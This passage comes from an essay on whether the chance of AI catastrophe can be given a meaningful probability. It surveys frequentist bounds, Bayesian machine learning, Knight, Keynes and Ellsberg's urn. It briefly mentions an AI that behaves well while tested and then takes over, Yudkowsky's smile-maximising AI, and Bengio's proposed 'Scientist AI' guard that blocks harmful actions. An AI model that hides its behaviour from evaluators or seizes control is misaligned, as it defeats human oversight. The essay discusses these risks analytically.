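The same mathematics shows why the training data cannot be used for this. A student who picks the best of M models by their mistakes on the same n cases must replace the 2 in the logarithm with 2M. With 10,000 cases, choosing among a million models raises the margin only to 3.0 points. But a small neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can take 2 to the power of 32 million forms, which raises the margin to about 3,300 points. On a fresh test set there is only one model to judge, so the margin is 1.4 points again.

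Alexander's 20 per cent has no such record. A student can reasonably ask which test set it came from, but there is only one case, and its outcome is not yet known. Many people draw too strong a conclusion from this. Hoeffding's formula limits what a sample can show about an error rate. It doesn't imply that an event outside every sample has no probability, or that only a sample could justify one.

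The bound also fails if future cases differ from the test cases, no matter how many cases were tested. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by building new test sets for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original recipe as closely as they could. Image classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, far more than sampling error can explain. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) assumes that test data follow the same distribution as training data. Even a long run of harmless AI models may therefore be weak evidence that a much more capable one will be harmless.

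### The Bayesian line

Machine learning also has a long Bayesian tradition. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which facts depend directly on which others. A full probability distribution over 30 yes-or-no facts about a patient requires more than a billion numbers, but a network needs at most 240 if each fact depends directly on at most three others. This reduction made Bayesian reasoning practical for computers. Still, in 2001 Pearl called himself only a "half-Bayesian", because he thought that much human knowledge is about causes and that probabilities alone cannot express it.

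In the 1990s David MacKay and Radford Neal applied Bayes' theorem to neural networks. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) cites MacKay's 1992 thesis and Neal's 1996 book. Ordinary training keeps one setting of the network's adjustable numbers, or weights. Bayesian training starts with a prior over all the settings, updates it on the data and averages the settings' predictions. Suppose two settings fit the data equally well, but one gives a patient a 90 per cent chance of returning and the other gives 30. The ordinary method gives the prediction of whichever setting it found. The Bayesian method gives 60 per cent, and the gap between the two predictions shows how much uncertainty the data left.

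Neal also studied infinitely wide networks. With suitable priors, these become Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Their predictions become less certain away from the data. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a paper calling for more Bayesian deep learning, report that Gaussian processes remain the Bayesian method of choice in areas such as scientific discovery. Wang and Yeung (2016), in *Towards Bayesian Deep Learning*, proposed using neural networks to perceive text and images and Bayesian models for higher-level inference, in applications such as recommending products.

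Bayesian methods are still uncommon for large networks, mainly because exact calculation takes too much computation. A prior is also hard to choose. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) observes that nobody can interpret what an individual weight does or, therefore, say in advance which values are plausible. It concludes that maximum likelihood, which picks the setting that makes the data most probable, scales to modern networks, whereas Bayesian inference does not. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) likewise places most work on neural networks in the maximum likelihood tradition. These are impressions, not counts of syllabuses or published papers, and they come from specialists who have some interest in presenting Bayesian methods as neglected. But researchers on the frequentist side describe the field similarly.

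The reasons people in machine learning use Bayes matter more for p(doom). Papamarkou and colleagues recommend it because it can learn from small samples, reduces tuning, and lets a system hand a decision to a human when the system is unsure. In one of their examples, from January 2024, two chat assistants wrongly agreed that a formula for sulphuric acid stood for osmium tetroxide, one stating 100 per cent confidence and the other 90. These researchers want programs whose stated confidence matches their accuracy, and one can want that without thinking that a rational person must have a credence in everything.

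Neal comes closer to the philosophers, since he thinks a prior should express what you believe about the problem. But in the comments on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, he recommends choosing a model and a prior, calculating the result, comparing it with your informal judgement, and going back to change the prior if the result looks unacceptable. He also suggests testing on held-out data, which Bayesian theory does not require but which is sensible because people make mistakes. Masrani goes further in *The Credence Assumption*. As a machine learning researcher, he treats decision theory as a tool, and he attributes the same attitude to most Bayesian statisticians, citing George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. Someone with this attitude can use Bayes' theorem routinely at work and still decline to give a p(doom).

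In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own, generates theories to explain what it observes, and answers questions by weighting those theories by their probability. It could act as a guard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action will do serious harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Such a guard would need probabilities for harms that have never happened, so the design includes a Bayesian approach to one-off events. It requires the machine, not people, to assign those probabilities, though someone would still have to give it a prior over theories.

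### Whose probability is it?

Theorists have also asked what it means to give one particular patient a 20 per cent chance of returning. The statistician Philip Dawid collected examples from public life in *On Individual Risk* (2014), including a violence-assessment program that gives a person a 26 per cent likelihood of committing a violent act, and President Obama's description of the raid on Osama bin Laden as a "55/45 situation". Dawid distinguishes views on which probability belongs to groups from views on which it belongs to individuals, and asks whether either kind of probability can be derived from the other.

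Inferring individual risks from group frequencies leads to the reference class problem, which Dawid concludes has no entirely satisfactory solution. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) makes a related criticism of work on algorithmic fairness, in which people infer what one person's score means from the frequencies in a group merely because the person belongs to it. If one starts instead with individual risks and asks what they imply about groups, the risks are essentially unique, but only relative to a specified body of information, and usually no computer can calculate them. Dawid calls individual risk "highly problematic at a deep philosophical level" but still useful to people who know the pitfalls.

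Dawid also finds it remarkable how little applied statisticians discuss what the probabilities in their models mean. A weather model, for example, may include a correlation between the temperatures in Greenwich and New York at noon on one particular day. Statisticians routinely estimate such quantities, although neither temperature belongs to an obvious series of repeats. One can interpret the correlation as an average over imaginary repetitions of the whole history of the Earth's weather, but Dawid considers that "closer to science fiction than to real science". So technical training can teach someone to calculate fluently with probabilities of single events without giving them a settled view of what those probabilities are.

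Computer scientists have tried to avoid the question of what a probability means by asking what would refute a model. In 2021, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a standard called outcome indistinguishability. It compares patients' real results with results simulated by tossing, for each patient, a coin weighted by the model's prediction. The model passes if no test in an agreed collection can distinguish the simulated results from the real ones. A model that gives every patient a 20 per cent chance of returning will fail if older patients return much more often than younger ones, because a test that counts returns among older patients will distinguish the two sets. A model can pass even if its predictions are not the true probabilities, which might all be 0 or 1.

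*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that when two models fit the data about equally well but disagree about individuals, their disagreement can be used to test them. Suppose the models disagree about 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, for whom model A predicts an average return rate of 30 per cent and model B predicts 10 per cent. If 240 of them return, the rate is 12 per cent. Hoeffding's margin for 2,000 cases is 3 points, so A is wrong about this group. Lowering A's predictions for the group by 18 points reduces its mean squared error there by 0.18², or about 0.03. The procedure then repeats with the next large group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a minimum amount, and error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end with two models that agree about nearly everyone.

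Roth and colleagues call individual probabilities unknowable but contestable. Their procedure guarantees that the models will largely agree, but not that they are correct. Nobody could tell from rainfall records whether each day had a 50 per cent chance of rain or whether God picked the rainy days at random before time began. The models may still differ about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest that people deliberate more over these cases, which is practical because there are few of them.

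None of this carries over to AI catastrophe. Each patient goes home from a given stay only once, but there are thousands of other patients, and the two sides must agree on the data or on how to sample more. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.01 per cent have no group of 2,000 finished cases on which to compare averages. Forecasts of 20 per cent and 60 per cent would both pass Dwork's standard, because whichever single result occurs would be plausible under either. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) obtains a guarantee for every individual case by making the forecaster random, but the frequency then comes from the forecaster's own random draws, which doesn't help anyone who wants to know about the world.

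### Alignment researchers who prefer frequentism

Some researchers who prefer frequentist methods still work on AI risk. Jacob Steinhardt, who now teaches at Berkeley, wrote *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* for LessWrong after gradually giving up, over two years, the view that everything should have a Bayesian explanation.

The main argument in the essay concerns a frequentist method that does not assume similar cases. Imagine betting on a long series of horse races with advice from N people. Each adviser starts with the same weight. After every race, you multiply each adviser's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small constant, and you spread your next bet in proportion to the weights. Your regret is the amount by which your total loss exceeds that of the best adviser. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and you choose η well for T races, then your average regret per race is at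 most

√(ln N / (2T)).

With a billion advisers and 10,000 races, this is about 0.03. The bound holds even if the horses change, the advisers copy one another, and an enemy fixes the results. It has the same form as Hoeffding's margin but requires no assumption about the distribution of the data. Steinhardt stresses that the guarantee is relative to the best adviser, so if all the advisers are useless, you will do badly too.

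He also notes that the method is Bayesian updating when η is 1 and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability an adviser gave to the actual result. The method then multiplies each adviser's weight by p, as Bayes' theorem does. A frequentist and a Bayesian may therefore run the same program and differ only about why it works. The frequentist points to a bound that holds whatever happens, and the Bayesian points to the fact that the weights are probabilities.

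The bound is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because T, the number of rounds, is too small. With a billion advisers and one round, the bound on average regret is 3.2, which is uninformative because average regret can't exceed 1. Dropping the assumption of a fixed distribution removes one obstacle to using past cases, but the method still requires a series of observed results.

Steinhardt finds the usual arguments for coherence weak. He compares the Dutch book argument to telling a trader, whose program is about to earn thousands of dollars, to stop and check that no subset of its trades could lose money. He makes a similar complaint about the complete class theorem, which guarantees that for any rule, some Bayesian rule does at least as well. In his terms, the theorem shows that Bayesian rules are local optima, but not which of those optima are good. Frequentists often provide a way to choose,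 such as minimising the largest possible loss, and many of their rules correspond to some prior.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments with his distinction between tools and laws. He regards Bayesianism as a "background epistemology", so he doesn't object to using a frequentist method that works. Steinhardt's example was recovering a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from a few measurements. If 20 out of 1,000 are not zero, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of positions. A Bayesian who weighs each one will never finish, while a standard non-Bayesian method usually finds the answer quickly. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that one algorithm is better than another at finding a point that both sides agree is good. He would give up Bayes only if it gave the wrong answer even with unlimited computing power and well-calibrated prior knowledge. He argued that a method that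 permits Dutch books fails by that standard, because some of its answers must be wrong.

This defence preserves the ideal but makes it less applicable in practice. A person estimating p(doom) has limited computing power and no well-calibrated prior knowledge of such events, so an ideal that applies only without these limitations lends little support to their number.

But Yudkowsky also raised a problem for the frequentist. Suppose an AI's task is to produce smiles, and so far it has always done so by making people happy. When it becomes capable enough, it fills the universe with tiny smiling faces. No one could have foreseen this from a guarantee based on its earlier behaviour. Yudkowsky suggested an AI that is uncertain about what its programmers want and asks them. Steinhardt sketched a frequentist equivalent, in which the AI can always ask the programmers but incurs a small penalty, say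 0.001, for doing so. He added that if we assume nothing, we can't rule out that moving a speck of dust would blow up the universe. A Bayesian gives that hypothesis a low prior, but Steinhardt worried that this makes the problem look solved when we still have to decide which assumptions are acceptable. The same problem applies to p(doom), because any prior for catastrophe, low or high, is such an assumption.

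In the dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso defends frequentism against his colleague Daniel Filan. Garriga-Alonso considers machine learning an "absolute victory" for frequentists, because Bayesian methods need far more computation for the same or worse results. He also doubts that every belief can be a probability. To learn an unknown function, a Bayesian needs a prior over all functions, and each choice, such as how wide to make a neural network, adds unintended assumptions. An infinitely wide network, for example, learns no internal features. Neal replied that this happens only with priors of finite variance, and that he had recommended others 30 years earlier. The exchange rather supports Garriga-Alonso's point, since it shows how much can depend on a detail of the prior that few people would question.

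Filan agreed that Bayesian machine learning performs poorly but did not think this was a victory for anyone. In his view, the field is on track to build systems that kill everyone because it understands too little about how its algorithms behave in new situations. He thought that trying methods and keeping what works is not enough if one of them might "play nice while you're being tested" and then take over. The two eventually agreed that frequentism has the advantage of describing algorithms people can actually run, that Bayesianism strictly applies only where computation is unlimited, and that AI needs a theory that both describes real algorithms and gives useful guidance. They still disagreed about how much beliefs that are not probabilities matter.

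Others questioned whether neural networks are evidence for either side. Neal attributed the success of large models more to trial and error than to any statistical theory. One commenter argued that the usual training algorithm tends to find simple solutions in roughly the way a Bayesian would, and Garriga-Alonso asked what the prior was supposed to be. The reply was that the prior is uniform over the network's weights, but that nobody fully understands what this implies about the functions the network computes.

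Another commenter defended numerical credences by comparing them to degrees Celsius. People felt warm and cold long before anyone had a scale, and they still misjudge temperatures, but the commenter argued that the scale is the right way to describe what they feel. The comparison works well for the idea that belief comes in degrees, but less well for p(doom). We trust a thermometer largely because it agrees with others in the same room, and estimates of p(doom) lack that agreement.

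### Events that are missing from the model

Bayesian and frequentist methods in machine learning both fail to account for events that nobody thought to include, a limitation that has received more attention since 2025. Lehman and colleagues argue that the field's mathematics excludes these "unknown unknowns", which is roughly what they mean by Knightian uncertainty. They mainly criticize reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The standard formalism specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. It typically assumes that the world will stay the same after training. Bayesian methods have the same limitation because someone must first define the hypotheses that are assigned probabilities.

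Their example is an agent that has learned to recognise edible mushrooms by the size and thickness of the cap, and then meets an unfamiliar species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. The network will output a probability that the mushroom is edible, perhaps a high one, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone. More training examples would make the network more accurate on familiar species without making that probability trustworthy. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of current systems keep changing. Some of their examples, such as self-driving cars confused by traffic lights on the back of a trailer, will probably soon be out of date, but the argument about the formalism does not depend on them.

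They recommend learning from biological evolution, which makes no forecasts. It produces a great variety of organisms, each a sort of bet about how to survive, and the ones that fail die out. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) takes up this idea and suggests that ordinary optimisation handles known unknowns, while unknown unknowns require an open-ended search for novelty. This seems a promising way to design robust machines, but it has an obvious defect as a way to deal with extinction, because evolution copes with surprises through the loss of most species, and humanity is a single species.

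Some researchers have tried to model surprises formally. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) models an agent whose awareness of the possible states grows, and proves a bound on its regret comparable to those for agents that never meet a surprise. The agent can use this method to learn after a surprise, provided that it survives. *Information Theory in Open-world Machine Learning Foundations, Frameworks, and Future Direction* (2025) covers systems that reject unfamiliar inputs and then learn new categories from them, and finds that the area still lacks a unified theory.

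*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that uses ordinary probabilities where they are available and assumes the worst elsewhere. Suppose one slot machine pays out 40 per cent of the time and another pays out at an unknown rate between 10 and 90 per cent. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over that range expects 50 per cent from the second machine and plays it. An infra-Bayesian agent plays the first, because the second might pay out only 10 per cent of the time. So far the design works only for simple problems like this, with a finite number of outcomes and no chain of decisions, and somebody still has to supply the limits of 10 and 90 per cent.

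The LessWrong post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* uses machine learning as an example of a possibility that a forecaster could fail to list. Someone 200 years ago who wondered whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have listed every science they knew or could imagine, and would very likely have left out computer science. They might have lowered their credence in physics to allow for sciences they couldn't imagine, but they would have chosen the size of that reduction by reasoning about their own ignorance, not by using a model of the future.

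People have named AI catastrophe and argued about it for decades, so it is not an unknown unknown in this sense. But they may be unable to list all the ways it could happen or be prevented. Carlsmith's six steps cover one route to disaster, through AI systems that seek power. The chance of a disaster by a route nobody has described would add to his 5 per cent, and a safeguard nobody has invented would reduce it. A larger test set would not measure either effect.

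## What did Knight mean by uncertainty, and what are economists taught?

Lehman and colleagues use "Knightian uncertainty" for events that nobody thought to put in a model. Knight himself separated uncertainty from risk to explain an old puzzle in economics. In the theory of perfect competition, firms bid up wages and undercut one another's prices until their owners make no profit, yet real owners make profits and losses all the time.

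### Why a known risk brings no profit

An owner agrees wages and other costs in advance and sells the product later, so a profit or loss appears when events differ from what people expected. But many accidents do not have this effect, as Knight showed with champagne. Nobody knows which bottles will burst in the cellar, but the share that do hardly changes. Suppose a bottle costs £10 to make and 5 per cent burst. Each surviving bottle then costs £10 / 0.95, or £10.53. Every producer knows this, and competition brings the price to that level, so customers pay for the breakages and the owner gains nothing from them. A producer too small to have a steady share of breakages can get the same result by buying insurance.

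Knight sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chance that a perfect die shows six without throwing it. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought that businesses hardly ever meet it. Nobody can calculate the chance that a building will burn that way, so insurers count fires among similar buildings to get a *statistical* probability. When people have no valid basis for grouping cases, they have only what Knight called *estimates*.

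Knight's example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer works out costs and sales as well as he can and forecasts the result. He probably also judges how far to trust this forecast, which Knight called making "an estimate of an estimate". Knight thought that this confidence affects the manufacturer's decision as much as the forecast itself. The manufacturer may express his confidence as a fraction, which makes it look like a probability, but he has no table of similar factories to base it on. Knight considered it "meaningless and fatally misleading" to speak of an objective probability that the judgement is correct.

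On this account, only estimates can lead to profit, because competitors have no common figure to build into their prices. When the manufacturer commits to wages and rents that reflect what most people expect, he keeps the difference if the market turns out better and bears the loss if it turns out worse.

Knight drew no sharp boundary between risk and uncertainty. He wrote that nothing is absolutely unique, so one could always work out the share of factory extensions that succeeded, though he doubted that any manufacturer would act on that figure. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London used little more than guesswork to insure businesses against the postponement of a coronation. Knight observed that if such guesses are competent and cautious, the premiums still cover the losses over many unrelated contracts. One can also group a single person's decisions and count how often that person was right.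 Knight thought that firms do this when they choose and pay managers, and Tetlock's scoring of forecasters relies on the same idea. On this approach, how far to trust a stranger's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe depends on how accurate the stranger's earlier forecasts were. But Knight added that people judge this ability within a more or less definite field, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions.

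Knight's views on how to act on such judgements are less well known. He imagined two people who may bet on an urn of red and black balls. One knows that three-quarters of the balls are red, and the other knows only that both colours are present. Knight accepted that the ignorant one, if he had to bet, would have to treat the colours as equally likely. More generally, he held that in a single, isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. He thought most decisions are not isolated, because gains and losses even out over a lifetime, but he made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction is an even clearer exception. On Knight's view, a p(doom) could not be a measurement, but his text gives little support for the conclusion that an unmeasurable danger should count for less than a measured one.

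### Keynes on matters without a calculable probability

Keynes published his *Treatise on Probability* in the same year as Knight's book. Zappia (2022) explains in *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics* that Keynes treated probability as a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it, so two people with the same evidence ought to have the same degree of belief. But Keynes denied that this degree is always a number. He thought that for some pairs of propositions, neither is more probable than the other, and they are not equally probable either.

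This goes further than Knight, whose manufacturer can state a fraction. It also conflicts with Savage's completeness axiom, and it describes someone who cannot say whether human extinction from AI is more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 137 of the 1,000 balls are red. Ramsey rejected Keynes's theory because he doubted that its logical relations existed, and after his criticism the theory became a minority view among philosophers of probability.

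Keynes returned to the subject in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), a reply to critics of his book on unemployment. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. About these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." War came two and a half years later, but that does not show whether someone who had put the chance at 60 per cent in 1937 would have had good grounds for it.

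Keynes knew that people have to act anyway, and that they then behave as if they had multiplied every advantage by its probability. He said they manage this by assuming that the present is a better guide to the future than experience suggests, assuming that current prices already reflect future prospects correctly, and copying one another in the hope that others know more. Opinions formed this way can change suddenly and violently, which he thought partly explained why investment fluctuates. Someone who says 10 per cent for AI catastrophe because respected people have said it is copying in this way. If many people do so, their agreement provides much less evidence than it seems to.

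Keynes may not have meant that such matters can't be measured at all. Zappia points out that Keynes wrote only of a "calculable" probability, and that in 1921 he had already sketched a way to reason with inexact probabilities, which later writers developed using ranges of probabilities.

### The dispute over Knight's meaning

Most economists have understood Knight to mean that people can assign probabilities under risk but not under uncertainty. This reading still dominated when Langlois and Cosgel (1993) set out to refute it in *Frank Knight on Risk, Uncertainty, and the Firm*. It has some support in the text, since Knight wrote that the idea of an objectively measurable chance is "simply inapplicable" to business decisions. It also made him easy to dismiss once economists accepted that a probability is a person's own assessment. They could then say that people always have one, so every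 case is one of risk.

*Knight on Risk and Uncertainty* (LeRoy and Singell, 1987) argues that Knight shared the modern assumption that people always act as if they had subjective probabilities, and that he used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets collapse. The cause can be moral hazard, when insured people take less care, or adverse selection, when the people who buy insurance are mainly those likely to claim. Several passages in Knight fit this reading. He insisted that businessmen do judge probabilities, and he offered "subjective probability" as another name for uncertainty. He also wrote that the uniqueness of business decisions does not by itself explain why nobody insures them. An owner with a guaranteed profit would have no reason to choose well, and an insurer cannot check what he was thinking.

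Langlois and Cosgel consider this an improvement, but they think it turns Knight into a forerunner of a theory he would have criticized. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, but everyone agrees on what a bad car is. Langlois and Cosgel argue that Knight was concerned with situations in which people do not even have such categories. On their reading, the manufacturer's first estimate is a judgement about what might happen at all, and only his second estimate is a probability. They rely on Knight's remarks that there is no basis for "classifying instances" and that profit would disappear if people knew all the possibilities and the probability of each.

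Both of the newer readings have a weakness. LeRoy and Singell seem to treat a secondary point as Knight's main one, since he called the typical uninsurable risk unmeasurable because nobody can classify it, and gave moral hazard as a further obstacle. Langlois and Cosgel take the classification seriously, but the "instances" in Knight's discussion of the factory look like other, comparable decisions rather than possible results of the same decision. On the plainest reading, an estimate has no adequate reference class, but people still form an opinion and often express it as a fraction.

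These readings classify AI catastrophe differently. "AI kills everyone before 2100" is about as clear a category as Langlois and Cosgel's example of a risk, "the house burns down". On their view, the ways it might happen could be uncertain in Knight's sense even if the event itself was not. LeRoy and Singell's definition hardly applies, because nobody would be alive to collect the insurance. On the plainest reading, the event is uncertain, but a person may still give it a probability of 10 per cent.

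### How economists came to learn Savage instead

Although the distinction comes from an economist, economists' theoretical training mostly teaches them to do without it and to accept numbers for one-off events.

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms for choosing between lotteries whose probabilities are known. Jacob Marschak reworked them in 1950 at the Cowles Commission, a research group that promoted mathematical economics, and made clear that his analysis did not cover what he took to be Knight's uncertainty. Savage's 1954 book removed this restriction by deriving the probabilities from a person's own preferences. Zappia uses archives to show that Savage was close to the economists at Cowles. They wanted rigorous models built on axioms that "seem unobjectionable", as their colleague Tjalling Koopmans put it, and Savage's theory provided them. By 1957 a leading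 textbook on decision theory had endorsed the theory, and economists soon did the same.

Milton Friedman, a former student of Knight's, left the distinction between risk and uncertainty out of his 1962 textbook. "I do not believe it is valid," he explained, in a passage Bhidé quotes in *Uncertainty and Enterprise*. Following Savage, Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Kenneth Arrow had remarked more gently that Knight's uncertainties behave surprisingly like ordinary probabilities, and that the gain from separating the two was unclear.

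According to *Probability and Uncertainty in Economic Modeling* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2008), the standard practice in economics is to assume that people have probabilistic beliefs about every source of uncertainty, update them by Bayes' theorem and maximise expected utility. Many models also assume that everybody starts with the same prior, or assume rational expectations, under which people's probabilities match those of the model itself.

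*Microeconomic Theory* (1995) by Andreu Mas-Colell, Michael Whinston and Jerry Green has long been a standard text for first-year doctoral students. Its chapter on choice under uncertainty deals mostly with lotteries whose probabilities are given. Subjective probability comes in the last section, with Daniel Ellsberg's challenge to Savage as a short example. Hal Varian's graduate textbook *Microeconomic Analysis* also treats Ellsberg's problem as a puzzle within a chapter on expected utility. A student who works through either book will learn that the problem exists but spend far more time on exercises in which everyone has exact probabilities.

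Economists learn a different approach to handling data. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, note that empirical economists use hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, which place no prior on the unknown quantities. An economist may therefore decline to give her own hypothesis a probability, then write a model in which every person assigns a probability to everything. Gilboa and Marinacci would like the people in the model to be as aware of their ignorance as the economist is of hers.

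They also argue that economists apply Bayesian ideas more ambitiously than statisticians or computer scientists do. Someone in 1900 might want to forecast which of the next 200 years will have a war. A statistician might assume that each year has the same unknown chance of war, put a prior on that chance and update it as data come in. If there were wars in 30 of the first 100 years, Laplace's rule would give 31/102, or about 30 per cent, for the following year. But wars affect the chance of later wars, since some exhaust countries and others leave them wanting revenge. Without the assumption of a constant chance, the forecaster needs a prior over all 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible histories.

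Making all the histories equally likely does not solve the problem, because the forecaster would then learn nothing from the record. Whatever happened in the first 100 years, exactly half of the remaining histories have a war in the following year, so the forecast would stay at 50 per cent for ever. To learn, the forecaster must favour some histories over others before seeing any of the record. Economic theory often assumes that people have a prior of this kind, and Gilboa and Marinacci question whether having one is the only rational way to think about such events.

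In *Frank Knight*, a chapter of *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé gives three reasons why Knight's idea failed to catch on. Knight wrote obscurely and buried his argument in qualifications. He also never followed the idea up or tried to gather researchers around it, and his later work was mainly criticism. Above all, economics became a discipline of equilibrium models and statistical tests, although Knight had predicted in 1921 that mathematical economics would probably remain "little more than a cult". Claims now had to be derived from axioms or tested against data, and Knight's claim, "no uncertainty, no profit", meets neither requirement. It follows from his definitions, it does not imply that more uncertainty brings more profit, and nobody can measure either quantity.

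Bhidé, who wants to revive Knight's ideas, makes economics sound more closed to them than it has been. Since the 1980s, economists have built many mathematical models of people who lack a single prior, and leading journals have published them. Economists took up uncertainty again largely because of an example about an urn, but they gave it its own axioms, a form that Knight disliked.

### Ellsberg's urn

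Ellsberg published the example in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion you aren't told. Someone will draw one ball at random. You choose between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £0 | £0 | 1/3 |
| B | £0 | £100 | £0 | 0 to 2/3 |
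| C | £100 | £0 | £100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| D | £0 | £100 | £100 | 2/3 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. Suppose such a person assigns a single probability to each colour. Choosing A over B means that P(red) > P(black). Choosing D over C means that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The argument assumes only that the person would rather win £100 than nothing, so no unusual attitude to money can remove the contradiction.

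The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, A and B both pay nothing, while C and D both pay £100, so the yellow outcome should not affect the choice within either pair. If we ignore the yellow column, C is the same bet as A, and D is the same as B. People choose A and D because the odds of those bets are known, and this preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Economists often call the unknown part of the urn "Knightian uncertainty", although Knight expected a person who had to bet on unknown colours to treat them as equally likely.

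Ellsberg relied on answers from colleagues and others he asked, but many experimenters have since tested the pattern. Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets reviewed 39 experiments in 2015 and found that, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects avoided ambiguity.

Aversion to unknown odds also depends on whether people compare them with known ones. In *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* (1995), Craig Fox and Amos Tversky asked students what they would pay for a ticket worth $100 if they correctly guessed the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. Students who considered two urns together offered an average of $24.34 for the urn with equal numbers of each colour and $14.85 for the urn with unknown numbers. Among students who considered only one urn, the aversion disappeared: they offered $17.94 for the known urn and $18.42 for the unknown one. Fox and Tversky concluded that people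 dislike unknown odds mainly when a comparison reminds them of what they do not know. If they are right, a p(doom) may seem more objectionable beside an actuary's figure than it does alone.

People also don't avoid ambiguity in every gamble. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2018 that people avoid it when they have a moderate chance of a gain, but are often indifferent to it, or even prefer it, when the gain is unlikely or the gamble involves a loss. An AI catastrophe would be a loss, so we cannot simply infer from Ellsberg's urn how people will react to an unknown chance of one.

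### Do people stand by their choices?

A Bayesian can treat Ellsberg's pattern as an error, like a mistake in arithmetic, which people would be expected to correct once they see that it conflicts with the axioms. Ellsberg reported that some did, while others reconsidered the axioms and kept their choices. Savage was among those who kept theirs when Ellsberg last tested him.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested business executives on several of the axioms and then discussed their answers with them. Most came to regard their violations as mistakes. Paul Slovic and Tversky suspected that the discussion had pressured the executives to agree. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they gave students written arguments both for and against the principle, and many continued to violate it. Their persistence makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a slip that anyone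 would correct on reflection, though it does not show that the choices are rational, since people also persist in plain errors.

### Can a single prior express ignorance?

Gilboa and colleagues argue that a rational person may reject Savage's axioms. They imagine Ann, who admits students to a doctoral programme. One applicant comes from a college she knows well, and about 60 per cent of similar students have succeeded. Another comes from a country she has no experience with, so she uses the programme's overall success rate, which is also 60 per cent. A Bayesian who uses these figures must be equally willing to bet on either applicant. Ann may reasonably prefer the first, because her figure for that applicant rests on evidence about similar students and the other is a default. Savage recognised that we feel surer of some probabilities than of others, but said he knew of no way to make the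 idea precise.

In an example from Gilboa and Marinacci, John and Lisa are 70, smoke and have high cholesterol. They consult five online calculators for their chance of heart disease over the next ten years. John's results range from 25 to 53 per cent, and Lisa's from 11 to 27. Savage's axioms require each of them to act on one number but don't help them choose it. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that if John and Lisa had good reasons for a particular number, other people should accept it too. If they have none, it is hard to see why they should base an important decision on an arbitrary figure. This is a strong argument against holding firmly to a particular p(doom), since the estimates of equally informed people differ far more than the calculators' results for John.

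Bayesians reply that ignorance shows up in how far new evidence moves a probability, as with the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias. One more success would raise Ann's figure for the unfamiliar country much more than her figure for the college she knows. So a single prior can distinguish the two applicants, though not in a bet on the next result alone. Gilboa and colleagues object that if Ann does not know what probability to assign, she is even less likely to know how to spread her belief over all the possible probabilities. But their alternative, in which Ann holds a range such as 55 to 65 per cent, also has exact limits, which she may find just as hard to justify.

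Another reply, which the decision theorist Howard Raiffa made in 1961, uses a coin. If you dislike the unknown odds in Ellsberg's urn, toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. With b black balls in the urn, your chance of winning is

½ × b/90 + ½ × (60 − b)/90 = 1/3,

whatever b may be. That is the same as the chance of red, so the ambiguity has gone. If you also have no reason to prefer black to yellow, Raiffa would say, you should value a bet on either as highly as a bet on red.

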